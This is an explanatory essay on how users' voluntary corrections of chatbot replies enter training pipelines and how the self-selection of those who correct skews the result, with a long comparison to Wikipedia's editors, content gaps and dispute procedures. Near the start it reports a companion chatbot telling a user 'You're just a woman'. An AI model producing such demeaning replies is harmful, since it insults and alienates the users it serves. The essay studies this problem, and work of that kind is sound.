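# Training chatbots on volunteer user corrections: can the skew of those who correct be removed?

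## How a user's correction can reach a chatbot's training

When a user gives a chatbot's reply a low rating, reports it, rewrites it or types an objection, the company that runs the chatbot may record that act and use it to train later models. Any such act is a correction, and a user who makes corrections unasked and unpaid is a corrector. Correctors include users of AI companions who object when the companion produces something sexist, racist or otherwise demeaning. AI companions are chatbots that play a friend, a partner or a fictional character over a long relationship.

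Suppose a woman asks her companion chatbot to listen to her and it replies, "You're just a woman." She types back that this is insulting, generates a new reply, and gives the old one a single star. This case is a composite. *User-Driven Value Alignment* (Fan, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) took the chatbot's line from a complaint on Reddit, and other users described regenerating replies and giving one-star ratings in interviews for the paper.

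### Where the correction goes

At first, her objection stays in the conversation. A language model, the program that produces the chatbot's text, generates each reply from the conversation so far, so the next reply draws on her complaint and on the regenerated line that replaced the insult. Many apps also keep a memory, a store of notes about the user that the software adds to later conversations. This may work quite well for her. Replika, a companion app, tells users that their votes and reactions make their own companion adapt, and advises them to keep reacting if it seems changed after an update, until it feels like itself again. But none of this requires the underlying model to change, and other users may not benefit. One person whom Fan and colleagues interviewed had coaxed a companion into behaving more gently over many chats, but reported that the same character still made discriminatory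 remarks to a new account.

The star goes into a feedback log, a database where the company stores ratings and reports with the replies they concern. Apps differ in what feedback they let users give. Replika users can upvote or downvote a message, or press longer to label it as loved, offensive, funny or meaningless. They can also use the "Report a problem" option to send a hostile message to Replika's staff with a short comment.

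A logged correction has no effect by itself. Staff may count the entries, read a sample of them, or never open them. They can also use them to evaluate new versions of a model. In an old, undated blog post, *Creating a safe Replika experience*, Replika described testing a new version of its model partly by whether users marked fewer of its replies "Offensive". Users who make corrections can therefore influence which model a company releases, even if none of their corrections enters the training data.

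To change other users' replies more directly, the correction has to affect the weights of a later model, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's output. Replika tells users that their feedback improves conversations for its whole community as well as for themselves. But Replika generates some replies with other companies' models, and its *Privacy Policy* bars those companies from training on its users' chats. If one of those models produced "You're just a woman", the star may help to retrain Replika's own software without changing the model that produced the line.

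### From a log to a training signal

Developers first train a chatbot's model on an enormous body of text. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data. Users' judgements can serve at this stage as a training signal, which is data used to determine which outputs the training makes more or less likely.

The company first collects conversations along with what users did in them. The woman's three acts differ greatly in usefulness at this stage. The star labels one reply. The regeneration leaves two replies to the same conversation, and if she continues from the second, the company may infer that she preferred it. This is a guess, because people also press the button out of curiosity. Her typed objection is the most informative because it gives a reason, but it can't be used for training until a person or another program finds it in the transcript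 and works out which reply it is about. If she had rewritten the reply herself, the company would have had an example of the text she wanted.

Engineers then filter the conversations. They remove private details and unsafe material, and they keep only a sample because a popular app produces far more conversation than anyone can use. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta does this for its companion characters, dropping near-duplicates and limiting each character to 3% of the conversations. These rules have sensible purposes, but they also affect whose corrections are kept. A safety filter that removes every conversation containing demeaning language could remove the woman's objection along with the insult.

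What remains has to become something a training process can use. The commonest form is preference data, records in which someone preferred one reply to another in the same conversation. There are never enough of them to cover everything a chatbot might produce, so the company trains a second model, the reward model, to predict the preferences. For a conversation x and a reply y it outputs a score r(x, y). A standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the scores of two replies a and b into a probability:

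P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(x, b) − r(x, a)))

If two replies have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. If a polite reply scores 2 and the insult scores 0, the formula gives the polite one an 88% chance. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. It does this by lowering the negative logarithm of the probability, which is 0.69 when the scores are equal and 0.13 when the preferred reply scores 2 points higher.

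So the reward model's score measures only what the people in the data tended to prefer. The company can also use the trained model to score replies in conversations whose users never rated anything, but those scores still reflect the preferences of the people who did. When a user stars a single reply, there is no second reply to compare it with, so a company can instead train a model to estimate how likely a user is to press a given button after a given reply. Nie and colleagues built several such models.

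The company can then use the reward model for reinforcement learning, in which the chatbot's model generates replies, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. Alternatively, the company can have the model generate several candidate replies to each conversation, keep the best one if its score clears a threshold, and train the model to imitate the replies it kept. The company can also skip the reward model and fine-tune directly on the preference pairs or on replies that users rewrote.

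Before release, the company tests the new model, often by giving it to a random share of users and comparing them with users who still have the old one. If the results look good, everybody gets the new model, and their conversations supply the next round of training data. That data includes no corrections from users who left because of the old model.

### What the providers' terms allow

A provider's terms determine whether it may train on a user's correction. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out, but it does not train on Temporary Chats, which keep no history. Even if a user has opted out, pressing thumbs up or thumbs down on a reply allows OpenAI to train on the entire conversation.

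Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, trains on ordinary chats if the user has chosen to allow it, according to its page *Is my data used for model training?*. When a user presses thumbs up or thumbs down, the company stores the whole conversation for up to five years, separates it from the user's ID, and may train on it. A user can change the general setting later, but this does not remove their data from models the company has already trained or begun to train, according to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy setting*.

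Such terms also affect who appears in the data. If someone opts out of training at OpenAI but rates a reply, that conversation can still be used, so the company may get data from cautious users mainly when a reply pleased or annoyed them enough to rate it. Separating feedback from users' identities protects the people who give corrections but makes it harder to learn later what sort of people they were.

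Companion apps tend to give users less say. Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Governance of Intimacy*, read the privacy policies and terms of service of six romantic companion platforms, three Western and three Chinese, and found that only three offered a way to opt out of training. Grok has a switch in its settings, Zhumengdao asks users to contact the company, and Maoxiang allows both. Zhan and colleagues add that the perpetual licences in the platforms' terms weaken even these choices. Replika, which they list as having no opt-out, uses user feedback and "small portions" of messages to train its safety software and improve the chatbot. It promises in its current policy to anonymise this data immediately. Training on chats by default is also common outside companion apps. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) examined six large developers and found that all of them did it,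 some without an opt-out.

A company may train on a correction but has not promised to, so the woman who gave the single star cannot tell from these terms whether her rating was used.

### Who is missing from the log

Correctors decide for themselves whether to take part, rather than being picked at random. This is called self-selection, and it means they may differ from people who don't take part. Whether the difference does any harm depends on the target population, the group whose judgement the company wants the training signal to represent. That might be all users of the app, the general public, or, when a reply demeans women, the women who use the app. The same corrections can represent one of these groups fairly well and another badly. Skew is a systematic difference between the correctors' judgements and those of the target population.

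People drop out at five points on the way to the log. First, they have to use the product, and someone who finds the idea of an artificial girlfriend repellent won't. Second, they have to see the statement. A man who chats with a kindly schoolteacher character may never see a line like "You're just a woman." Third, they have to notice that something is wrong with it, and the same words from a character written as a playboy can pass for good acting. Fourth, they have to act, which takes some energy and some belief that acting helps. Plenty of people might sooner close the app or start over with another character. Finally, the company has to record the act and keep it. This fails if the user only complained in words that no one extracts, if the chat was in a mode that the provider leaves out of training, or if a filter removed it.

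Modest differences at these points multiply. The chance that a person leaves a usable correction is the chance that they use the product, times the chance that a user sees the statement, and so on through to the correction being recorded. If one group is one and a half times as likely as another to get past each of three of the five points, it leaves about 3.4 times as many corrections per person. Differences can also cancel, for instance if the people who notice the most errors are the first to stop using the product. Unequal numbers skew the corrections only where the groups judge differently.

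Collecting more ratings reduces random error but doesn't remove skew. Suppose 30% of an app's users would call a certain reply offensive, and these users are three times as likely as the rest to rate it. Then about 56% of the ratings will be "offensive". With a hundred ratings, chance will typically move that figure by about five percentage points in either direction. With a million, this random error shrinks to about a twentieth of a point, but the figure settles at 56%, not 30%. The remaining gap is skew, and its size depends on how strongly users' likelihood of rating a reply is correlated with their judgement of it.

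Training on volunteer corrections therefore raises two questions. The first is whether a model fine-tuned on them moves towards the judgement of the target population or only towards that of the correctors. The second is whether, where those judgements differ, anyone can detect the difference and remove it between the user's click and the new model's release.

Wikipedia is the natural comparison because self-selected, unpaid volunteers write it too, and its lasting content gaps match the make-up of those volunteers. These gaps are subjects or groups that it covers less, or less well, than their importance warrants. But Wikipedia's editors all work on one public text, where others can see a change and undo it, while chatbot users make corrections in chats that other users never see.

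## How the make-up of Wikipedia's editors shows in its content

Anyone may edit Wikipedia, and most of the people who do are men. The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts the site, runs a survey of active editors called Community Insights every other year. In the 2024 results, 80% of respondents identified as male, 14% as women and 5% as gender diverse, and 4% preferred not to say, according to Wiki Education's *Wikipedia is missing people and perspectives* (2025). (Respondents could choose more than one category.) These are still the latest figures. The Foundation sent out the next survey on 16 April 2026, but its project page for *Community Insights 2026* shows no results yet.

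### Who edits and who reads

Editor surveys have a self-selection problem of their own, because people choose whether to answer them. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Wikipedia demographics* raised this problem about the first large editor survey, held in 2008. Russian speakers were the largest language group among its respondents, although the Russian edition was only the eighth largest. Later researchers drew better samples and adjusted for who had answered. *The Most Important Laboratory for Social Scientific and Computing Research in History* (Hill and Shaw, 2020) reviewed their work and found a range of estimates, none of which overturned the conclusion that editors are mostly men.

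Less is known about where editors live. The newest evidence comes from Baker, Al-Qrize and Al Sawadi (2026), in *Wikipedia as a sociotechnical phenomenon*. They chose 80 English articles, half on stable subjects and half on politically or culturally controversial ones, and added 20 Arabic articles for comparison. They collected what was publicly known about the most active editors for January 2021 to March 2025. This gave them 800 observations, each pairing an article with one of its editors, so a person who worked on several of the articles can count several times.

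In 14.2% of these observations the editor publicly identified as female. In 67.9% the editor was in North America, Western Europe, Australia, New Zealand or Japan, which together have well under a fifth of the world's people. The 14.2% is very close to the survey's 14%, but the match means less than it seems because the other 85.8% includes editors who don't disclose their gender, and women who expect harassment have a good reason not to. A hundred chosen articles, many of them controversial, also can't represent the whole site.

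Most of Wikipedia's readers are men, but the imbalance is smaller than among its editors. In *Global Gender Differences in Wikipedia Readership*, Johnson, Lemmerich and colleagues surveyed 65,031 readers of 14 language editions in 2019 and weighted the answers so that respondents' reading behaviour matched that of readers in general. About two-thirds of readers on any given day were men, ranging from 54% on the Romanian edition to 75% on the Persian one. If women are a third of readers and 14% of editors, a man who reads Wikipedia is about three times as likely as a woman who reads it to edit it too. This estimate is rough because the two surveys are five years apart and cover different languages. The choice of target population matters because women's share of editors is less than half their share of readers, but less than a third of their share of the world's population.

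Active editors are also a small fraction of those who have ever edited. Seets, Lieb and Smith (2026) report in *Wikipedia at 25* that more than 600,000 accounts across all languages made at least one edit in the previous 30 days, 45% of them on the English edition. More than 15 million registered users have edited the English edition, so fewer than 2% of them were active in those 30 days. Across all editions, Wikipedia has averaged about 508 million page views a day over the past decade.

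With so few people at work, one person's project can change a whole edition. The linguist Sverker Johansson built a program that writes articles in Cebuano, a language of the southern Philippines, and the Cebuano edition now has more articles than any other except the English one, though it has few active users. The German edition has about 6,000 regular contributors for more than three million articles. According to The Signpost (2025), Wikipedia's volunteer-written newspaper, it had about twice as many volunteers in 2008 and about a quarter as many articles.

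### What is missing

Roughly 20% of the biographies on English Wikipedia are about women, according to *Women are somewhat under-represented on the English-language Wikipedia* (Koren, 2025). *Exploring Wikipedia Gender Diversity Over Time* (Yunus, Chen and Demartini, 2025) reports 17.13%. Its dataset covers about 83% of the material on people and leaves out anyone whose gender the researchers couldn't find, which may explain the difference. In that dataset, men outnumber women in every type of biography except those of beauty queens, models and Playboy Playmates.

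The share of Wikipedia biographies that are about women is rising. Yunus and colleagues found that about 7% of the biographies editors created in 2001 were about women, compared with 23% of those from 2022. The share across all biographies changes more slowly because it includes the large number of older articles. A gap like this can therefore last for many years after the habits that produced it have ended.

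Geographic gaps are at least as large, though the best-known numbers are old. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute found in 2011 that 84% of the articles tagged with a location were about places in Europe or North America. Antarctica had more articles than any country in Africa or South America. The institute's researchers later found that contributors in low-income countries wrote more about high-income countries than about their own, so a wider range of editors may not be enough to close these gaps.

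The evidence on race comes more from comparisons and individual cases than from running totals. Hill and Shaw conclude from the research up to 2019 that women and people of colour are less likely to have articles than white men of similar notability. In *"Too Soon" to Count?*, Lemieux, Zhang and Tripodi (2023) studied biographies of academics that editors had proposed for deletion (843 of them, according to The Signpost, 2023) and concluded that editors apply the standard for inclusion unevenly by race and gender. They scored each person's online presence, to imitate the web search that editors are supposed to make before proposing a deletion, and read the discussions about the deleted pages.

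### From editors to articles

The make-up of Wikipedia's editors affects its content only if it affects what editors do. Men could be the majority both of editors and of the subjects of biographies without the first fact causing the second.

The make-up of Wikipedia's editors may show most obviously in what they choose to write about. Johnson and colleagues found that women and men each read relatively more biographies of their own gender. If people write about what they like to read about, a mostly male group of editors will produce mostly biographies of men without anybody intending it. Editors' interests can also differ from readers' in ways unrelated to gender. Afshar and colleagues found that in medical and biological articles, readers look mostly for topics close to human life, while editors put their citations into basic science such as cell biology. Bayer and Czarking0 (2026) list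 this finding in *Women in blue?*, a research round-up for The Signpost.

Some editors may write pages about themselves. *The representation of female economists on Wikipedia* (Venus, 2024) compared editors who had created only one page with editors who had created several. The share of women among the economists they wrote about was about seven percentage points lower for the one-page editors. This would make sense if some one-page editors were men writing their own biographies, but Venus couldn't observe that directly and treats the evidence as tentative.

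Editors also judge whether a subject deserves an article, which Wikipedia calls notability. The physicist Donna Strickland had no page when she won the Nobel Prize in 2018. *Survival of the Notable* (2024) reports that editors had drafted her biography, but it never appeared because she did not seem notable enough. The paper also reports the case of Clarice Phelps, the first African American woman to help discover a chemical element, whose entry editors deleted in 2019, restored and deleted again.

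The case of Lois K. Alexander Lane is less famous but more informative, because independent sources about her existed. She founded two museums of Black fashion, and *The Washington Post* published her obituary. Eight years after her death, volunteers wrote her biography and linked to seven credible independent sources. Another editor then moved it out of the main encyclopedia, describing her as a person "not yet shown to meet notability guidelines." Tripodi found the case in the page's history after a new editor suggested looking at it (*Ms. Categorized*, 2021).

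Tripodi's main evidence comes from deletion nominations. Any registered user can nominate a page for deletion, and editors then debate for about a week whether to keep it. Tripodi collected all 22,174 biographies of men and women nominated from January 2017 to February 2020. Women made up over 25% of the nominations each month but only 17% to 18% of existing biographies. Editors voted to keep about 25% of the nominated women and 17% of the nominated men. Tripodi counts every "keep" as a mistaken nomination, since editors decided that the person did qualify, and concludes that editors mistake notable women for unimportant people more often than they do notable men.

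If women are the subjects of 17.5% of biographies and 25% of nominations for deletion, editors nominate a woman's page about 1.6 times as often as a man's. This comparison uses all existing biographies as its baseline, but editors often nominate a page soon after someone creates it, within hours in some of Tripodi's cases. New pages also include a larger share of women than old ones do. If most nominations fall on new pages, part of the excess comes from the pages' age and not from anyone's view of women. The Signpost (2021) criticised the paper for not controlling for confounders, meaning other differences between the two groups of pages that could produce the same result.

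The higher "keep" rate is also ambiguous. Editors who want to close the gender gap watch over the pages they help to create, and one group built a bot that alerts its members when somebody nominates one for deletion. Their efforts could save more women's pages even if the nominators judged men and women alike. Defending pages still takes these editors' time. Several told Tripodi that they dislike deletion discussions so much that they avoid them and try to improve the article instead, which leaves more of the decisions to a small number of long-standing users.

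Other researchers have also found more challenges to women's pages but no clear difference in deletions. On the German edition in 2020, Martini found that editors questioned women's biographies and argued over them more often, but did not delete them more often. Among economists, Venus found that women's pages were nominated for deletion more often before adjusting for their careers, with no statistically clear difference afterwards. Deletions were too rare in that sample to have caused much of the gap, and most of the missing women had never had a page.

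Gender differences have also been found within the articles that do exist. Tripodi cites earlier research in which women's biographies, and articles on subjects that interest women, were less developed than others. But David Alvarez-Ponce and Niveda Iyengar found that among US biology professors, women's biographies now tend to be longer than those of men with the same h-index, a measure of how often other researchers cite someone's papers. Venus counted the links to each economist's page from elsewhere on Wikipedia and found that women's pages had about 29 fewer. The difference disappeared once Venus accounted for how long each page had existed, because women's pages were newer and other editors had had less time to link to them.

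### Does Wikipedia only mirror its sources?

Wikipedia's notability rule could plausibly explain all these gaps instead. A subject must have received "significant coverage in reliable sources that are independent of the subject," a requirement that boundary 2 (2018) quotes and criticises from the standpoint of women's history. For most of written history, writers treated women as unworthy of attention, so an editor who applied the rule with perfect fairness would still cover far more men than women. Katherine Maher, a former head of the Wikimedia Foundation, has similarly argued that Wikipedia can only represent what published sources cover, and that these have favoured white men.

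If Wikipedia only mirrors its sources, a man and a woman with equal published records should be equally likely to have a page, but if editors add a skew of their own, the man should be more likely to have one. To test this, researchers need a list of people who might deserve an article, compiled without using Wikipedia, and some measure of each person's record. Academics suit this well because they have publications, citations and prizes that can be counted.

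Venus covers more than 32,000 economists from 2001 to 2019. In an average year, 4.3% of the men had a Wikipedia page, and women were 53% less likely to have one. Among women and men with similar publications, citations, editorial posts, fellowships and prizes, the gap was 16%. It fell to 9%, which was only marginally significant, after also adjusting for how long each person had been publishing. About five-sixths of the original gap was therefore associated with differences in records and seniority.

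If journals and prize committees undervalue women's work, adjusting for publications and prizes hides that unfairness, and Wikipedia still passes it on to readers. The adjustment therefore doesn't necessarily clear Wikipedia of blame for five-sixths of the gap. The remaining 9% isn't a pure measure of editors' bias either, because men and women may differ in something that Venus didn't measure, such as press coverage.

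The differences between fields are a problem for both explanations in their simple forms. Among psychologists, a raw gap of 61% shrank only to 31% after similar adjustments. Among mathematicians, there was no clear raw gap, and women were 72% more likely to have a page than men with comparable records. If Wikipedia only reflected published records, equally accomplished women should not fare so differently from one field to the next. But the editors of all these pages come from the same mostly male community, so its gender balance can't explain the difference by itself.

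Changes over time support the same conclusion. Female economists had fewer pages than comparable men until 2016, about as many in 2017 and 2018, and more in 2019. In Alvarez-Ponce and Iyengar's census of 5,825 biology professors at US research universities, women became more likely than men to have a biography in 2022. By 2024, 9.36% of the women and 7.47% of the men had one, according to WIA Report's *Women Biology Faculty Are More Likely Than Their Male Peers* (2026). The women held more junior posts on average, so seniority cannot explain their lead. Bayer and Czarking0 also describe a survey of 1,839 professors in Germany, in which Spagert, İnal and Wolf found that women in science and technology were more likely than their male colleagues to have a German biography, with no difference in other fields. Earlier analyses of sociology, economics and physics had found men about twice as likely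 as women to have a page, according to PsyPost's *Female biology professors are now more likely to have a Wikipedia page*.

Over the same years the editors' gender make-up hardly changed. Men were more than 80% of respondents in the 2008 survey and 80% in 2024. But some editors did change how they spent their time. Venus separated editors who belonged to groups devoted to the gender gap, such as Women in Red, from everyone else. Since 2011, members of these groups had strongly favoured women, while other editors had chosen men and women with similar records about equally often. Both sets of editors had the same economists and published sources to choose from, but they made different selections. This is the best evidence that Wikipedia does more than reflect its subjects and sources. However, it is evidence about editors' aims, not directly about their gender. Nobody has randomly assigned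 editors to Wikipedia to see what a different group would write.

Studies that look beyond academics support the view that editors have added bias of their own. *Traces Of Unequal Entry Requirement For Illustrious People On Wikipedia* analysed how historical figures' pages connect to one another, and found that women got a page only when they had more significant connections than men, though the difference is narrowing. An older comparison with *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, quoted in *boundary 2*, found that a given woman was more likely to appear in Wikipedia because it is so much larger, but that closer analysis still showed signs of bias.

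Researchers can separate the two explanations fairly well for academics. Published records account for most of the historical gap in economics and about half of it in psychology, and editors' choices most likely explain much of the rest and the recent reversals. Nobody can make the same calculation for most other subjects, because there is no census of the midwives, market traders or village musicians who might have deserved an article, and no citation count to compare them by. The worst gaps are probably ones that researchers can't measure and that campaigners therefore can't work through name by name.

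### Silence in place of error

Wikipedia's volunteers write about what interests them, so a subject that none of them cares about gets no article. Any reader can notice a false sentence, but a missing article gives nobody anything to correct. Readers also cannot tell from the absence whether the subject is unimportant or merely unpopular with editors.

Even mistakes can go unmarked for years on pages that few volunteers visit. In 2025 the German newspaper *Frankfurter Allgemeine Sonntagszeitung* took a random sample of more than 1,000 articles from the German edition. Its reporters used AI to search them for errors and counted a problem only if two human checkers agreed. According to The Signpost, at least 20% of the articles contained outdated information. About 8,000 pages had a notice warning readers of this, but the sample implied that more than 600,000 needed one. Some of the newspaper's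 complaints were wrong, but far too few to explain the difference. Articles that suddenly become popular tend to improve quickly, but almost 90% of page views go to the 99% of articles that are not receiving such attention at any given time.

A company that reads its feedback log is much like someone who counts those 8,000 notices. The log shows only where correctors have looked, so a reply that has drawn no complaint may still be harmful. The company could do what the newspaper did and check replies at random, using people it picks instead of volunteers. But it can't compare the log with an outside list, as Venus did with economists, because no list exists of all the demeaning things a chatbot might produce.

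Chatbots also differ from Wikipedia on topics that volunteers have not covered. A reader who searches Wikipedia for Lois Alexander Lane and finds no article at least knows that something is missing. A chatbot replies anyway, and a reward model trained on corrections to other replies may have shaped its reply.

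## What Wikipedia's reverts and dispute procedures can and cannot correct

Anyone who objects to a change on Wikipedia can usually undo it in seconds. Editors who still disagree can take the dispute through a series of discussions, and it may eventually reach an elected committee. If this worked perfectly, the make-up of the editors might hardly matter, because someone would eventually object to every slanted sentence and be able to show why.

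### One sentence and its opponents

Suppose an editor adds a sentence to the biography of a chemist who died in 1950. The editor writes that her supervisor took the credit for her main discovery, and cites a recent history of the laboratory. Nobody has to approve the sentence, and readers see it straight away.

A second editor, who watches the page, thinks this is unfair to the supervisor and removes the sentence. This is a revert, which undoes another editor's work by restoring an earlier version of the page. The second editor needs no permission either, though Wikipedia expects a reason in the short note that accompanies each edit.

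Wikipedia calls it edit warring when editors repeatedly undo each other's changes. Its three-revert rule forbids anyone to make more than three reverts on one page within 24 hours. The limit applies to each person, so opening a second account doesn't raise it. Breaking the rule usually leads to a 24-hour block from an administrator, an experienced volunteer whom other editors elect to hold extra powers. Administrators may also block people who keep edit warring without exceeding the limit, even if their edits were right. Some reverts are exempt, such as those that remove obvious vandalism or badly sourced claims about living people, but there is no exemption for reverting an edit merely because it is slanted.

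Wikipedia's three-revert rule limits each editor separately, so it favours the side with more editors. If three editors want a sentence removed and one wants it kept, the three can make nine reverts a day against the other's three without breaking the rule. An administrator may still decide that they are edit warring, but the software doesn't detect this, so someone has to notice and report it.

The two editors are supposed to stop reverting and move to the article's talk page, a public page where anyone can join the discussion. There they argue mostly about sources. Wikipedia's neutrality policy requires an article to represent the views in reliable published sources fairly and in proportion, so the editors have to ask whether the history of the laboratory is reliable and whether other historians agree with it. Many disputes end here with a compromise. The article might say that one historian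 blames the supervisor, and name the historian.

If they can't agree, either of them can open a request for comment, which is a short, neutrally worded question, such as whether the article should mention the supervisor's conduct. Software adds the request to public lists and notifies some of the editors who have signed up for such notices. Any editor may reply, and discussion usually lasts about a month.

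An experienced editor who took no part may then close the discussion and summarize the outcome. According to Wikipedia's advice on closing discussions, the closer should weigh each argument by its strength under existing policy. The number of editors on each side matters but can't settle the question alone, so two editors who cite good histories of the laboratory could prevail over ten who just dislike the sentence. If the closer finds no consensus, the article normally keeps the wording it had before the dispute, and the chemist's biography would still omit the supervisor.

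Fame doesn't help an editor much in these discussions. In November 2025 Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, wrote on the talk page of the article "Gaza genocide" that a neutral version would note that various bodies had described Israel's actions as genocide or rejected that description. One editor replied, "Show your homework and argue your position," and added that Wales was just another editor. Wilmot (2026) explains in *A Wikipedia Of Alternative Facts?* that other editors were angry partly because they had already spent a huge amount of time weighing the evidence.

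If the editors in the chemist dispute start to insult each other or misrepresent sources, the case can go to the Arbitration Committee, a panel of volunteers elected by editors. The committee judges how people have behaved, not whether the supervisor took the credit. Administrators don't decide that either. According to Wikipedia, they are mainly concerned with policy and behaviour and have no authority to settle content. The committee can impose a topic ban, which keeps an editor away from one subject, or a site ban, which under Wikipedia's banning policy forbids all editing. It can also lower the limit on a set of pages from three reverts to one. These measures may remove some of the people arguing about the sentence, but the editors who remain still have to settle its content.

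### Does arguing make articles more neutral?

Shane Greenstein and Feng Zhu of Harvard Business School made the best-known attempt to measure this. For *Is Wikipedia Biased?* (2012), they searched the January 2011 versions of 28,382 articles on US politics for phrases that members of one party in Congress used more than members of the other. "Civil rights" counted as Democratic, for example, and "illegal immigration" as Republican. They gave each article a slant score based on the phrases it contained.

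Wikipedia's early political articles leaned Democratic on average, and the average later moved towards the middle. Greenstein and Zhu found that this happened mainly because newer articles leaned the other way, and that revision of existing articles contributed little. In a second paper on the same decade of articles, *Collective Intelligence and Neutral Point of View*, they found that articles with more contributors were more neutral. But most articles attracted little attention, and most stayed close to their original slant.

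They later compared about 4,000 Wikipedia articles on politics with their counterparts in *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. Wikipedia's articles were more slanted, and more often towards the Democrats, when few people had revised them. Together, the three papers support the modest claim that heavily edited pages tend to be less slanted, and that most pages aren't heavily edited.

The measure can score a fair article as slanted because of its subject. An article about civil rights law, for example, can hardly avoid the phrase "civil rights". The method also places neutrality midway between two American parties, and editors in Nairobi or Oslo have no reason to aim for that point. These problems matter less when researchers compare an article with its own earlier versions, since the subject stays the same.

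Simple arithmetic suggests why numbers help on busy pages. Let p be the share of editors who would object to a slanted sentence, and let n be the number who read it closely. If they arrive independently, the chance that at least one of them objects is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If one editor in ten would object, the chance that at least one does is 27% when three editors read the page and 96% when thirty do. These figures assume that editors arrive independently, but they choose pages that interest them, so the share who would object can be much lower on one page than across the site. If that share is zero, no one will object however many editors read the page.

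Contributions can also become more moderate because people leave. Greenstein, Grace Gu and Zhu examined this in *Ideology and Composition Among an Online Crowd* (2021), again using articles on US politics. Contributors tended to work on articles that slanted against their own views, which brings opponents together. But changes in who was contributing accounted for 80% to 90% of the moderation over time, as the most biased contributors wrote less. Only the small remainder came from individuals moderating what they wrote. This process therefore corrects slant largely by changing the group, and the people who remain may not resemble the public.

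Feng Shi, Misha Teplitskiy and colleagues studied the mix of editors more directly in *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds* (2019). They estimated editors' politics from how much each one contributed to conservative or liberal articles, and checked the estimates against how some of them described their own politics in a survey. Then they analysed millions of edits to articles on politics, social issues and science. Articles edited by a balanced mix of liberals and conservatives ranked higher on Wikipedia's own quality scale than articles edited by like-minded people or moderates. The advantage was clearest for politics but also appeared in the other two fields. On talk pages, the mixed groups argued at greater length, kept more to the substance and appealed to Wikipedia's policies more often.

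This is good evidence that the rules help opponents to work together, and Hill and Shaw's review describes the finding as one of the more exciting lines of research on article quality. But the study is observational, and important subjects may attract both a politically mixed group and more careful work. Wikipedia's quality scale also covers completeness and referencing, so a high rating doesn't prove that an article is neutral. The diversity measure covers only the politics of people who edited, so an article on childbirth could count as perfectly balanced even if no women had worked on it.

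Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow ran experiments for *Editorial Bias in Crowd-Sourced Political Information* (2015) in which they added true statements to the Wikipedia pages of US senators, choosing at random whether each was positive or negative and whether it had a citation. Within 12 hours, editors were 36% more likely to remove the negative statements than the positive ones, and after three days the difference was still 29%. A citation made a statement less likely to be removed but did not eliminate the difference. Kalla and Aronow found no such bias on the pages of retired and dead senators.

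The senators' pages all came under the same policies, so the policies can't explain the contrast. A more likely explanation is that staff and supporters watch the pages of politicians who still hold office, although the experiments couldn't show who made the removals or why. Reverts on these pages added slant even when the unflattering fact had a source.

We can be less confident that the better argument won after a long edit war. Taha Yasseri and colleagues found in *Dynamics of Conflicts in Wikipedia* (2012) that editors often reach consensus in reasonable time, even on controversial pages, and that a small number of people do most of the fighting. Long conflicts tended to end because editors were exhausted, outsiders intervened or one side outnumbered the other.

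### Who is still there afterwards

A revert may remove a bad sentence and discourage the person who wrote it. Aaron Halfaker, Aniket Kittur and John Riedl studied both effects in *Don't Bite the Newbies* (2011), using 400,000 revisions. Reverts strongly discouraged editors from contributing, but the researchers estimated that Wikipedia still gained more good work from reverts than it lost by driving people away. The damage was greatest when a much more experienced editor reverted a new one.

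Two years later Halfaker, Stuart Geiger and colleagues connected this to the fall in the number of active editors since 2007. In *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (2013), they judged the early edits of a sample of newcomers and found that people's intentions were not much worse than before. But established editors were rejecting more of what well-meaning newcomers wrote, often with software that lets someone undo an edit and send a standard warning in a couple of clicks, and newcomers whose work was rejected this way were less likely to stay. Wikipedia had adopted these tools to deal with the heavy vandalism that its popularity had brought. Established editors also became less and less likely to accept changes to policy, especially from newer editors.

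Reverting newcomers preserves skew if they are more varied than the editors who revert them. That seems likely, given who the existing editors are, but the study of newcomers did not test it. Hill and Shaw cite research suggesting that Wikipedia's existing communities may deter women, and their own work contradicts the common belief that the site has avoided hierarchy and kept its early leaders from becoming entrenched.

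Wikipedia's shortage of volunteers makes it harder to treat newcomers patiently. The English edition has had about 40,000 regular contributors since 2010 and now has more than seven million articles, or at least 175 per contributor. It has just over 800 administrators, down from almost 1,800 in 2011. Ryan McGrady, a researcher and long-time editor who analysed two decades of moderation records, gives these figures in Techdirt's *What 20 Million Bans Reveal About The Stress On Wikipedia’s Volunteers* (2026) and concludes that editors have put article quality ahead of recruiting and keeping newcomers.

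*Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker, 2021) reports that Wikipedia edits highlighted as suspicious were reverted more often, but that the increase was, surprisingly, greatest for established editors rather than outsiders. A program scores each edit for the risk that it is damaging, and a filter highlights those above a threshold in the list of recent changes. Edits just above the threshold are almost the same as those just below it, so a sudden jump in reverts at that point must come from the highlighting itself.

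Editors were already suspicious of people who had no account. The flags drew attention to bad edits by everyone else, which made the treatment of the two groups somewhat more equal. Other editors were also less likely to undo a revert of a flagged edit, which suggests that the extra reverts were mostly reasonable. TeBlunthuis and colleagues warn that the relationship is complex and depends on the setting. Still, much of the unfairness in this case came from people's habits, and a program reduced it.

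A different weakness of requests for comment is that nobody may close them. For *Deliberation and Resolution on Wikipedia* (2018), Jane Im, Amy Zhang and colleagues collected 7,316 requests from seven years of English Wikipedia and interviewed ten people who often close them. They report that many discussions lingered without a formal closure that would have helped. Whether a request was resolved depended partly on how interested and experienced its participants were. A model based on such features could predict with 75.3% accuracy which requests would go stale, and it was nearly as accurate within a week of a request's opening. Closing is unpaid, and long, bitter discussions take the most work to close, so some of the disputes that most need an impartial reader don't get one.

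Editors who keep losing disputes also leave. *Rule Ambiguity, Institutional Clashes, and Population Loss* (Steinsson, 2023) traces how English Wikipedia came to take a firm line against pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The neutrality policy could be read in different ways, and editors who wanted fringe ideas treated sympathetically lost early disputes over what it meant. Many of them left, which made later disputes easier for their opponents to win. Wikipedia became more reliable as a result, so readers can benefit when one side of an argument leaves.

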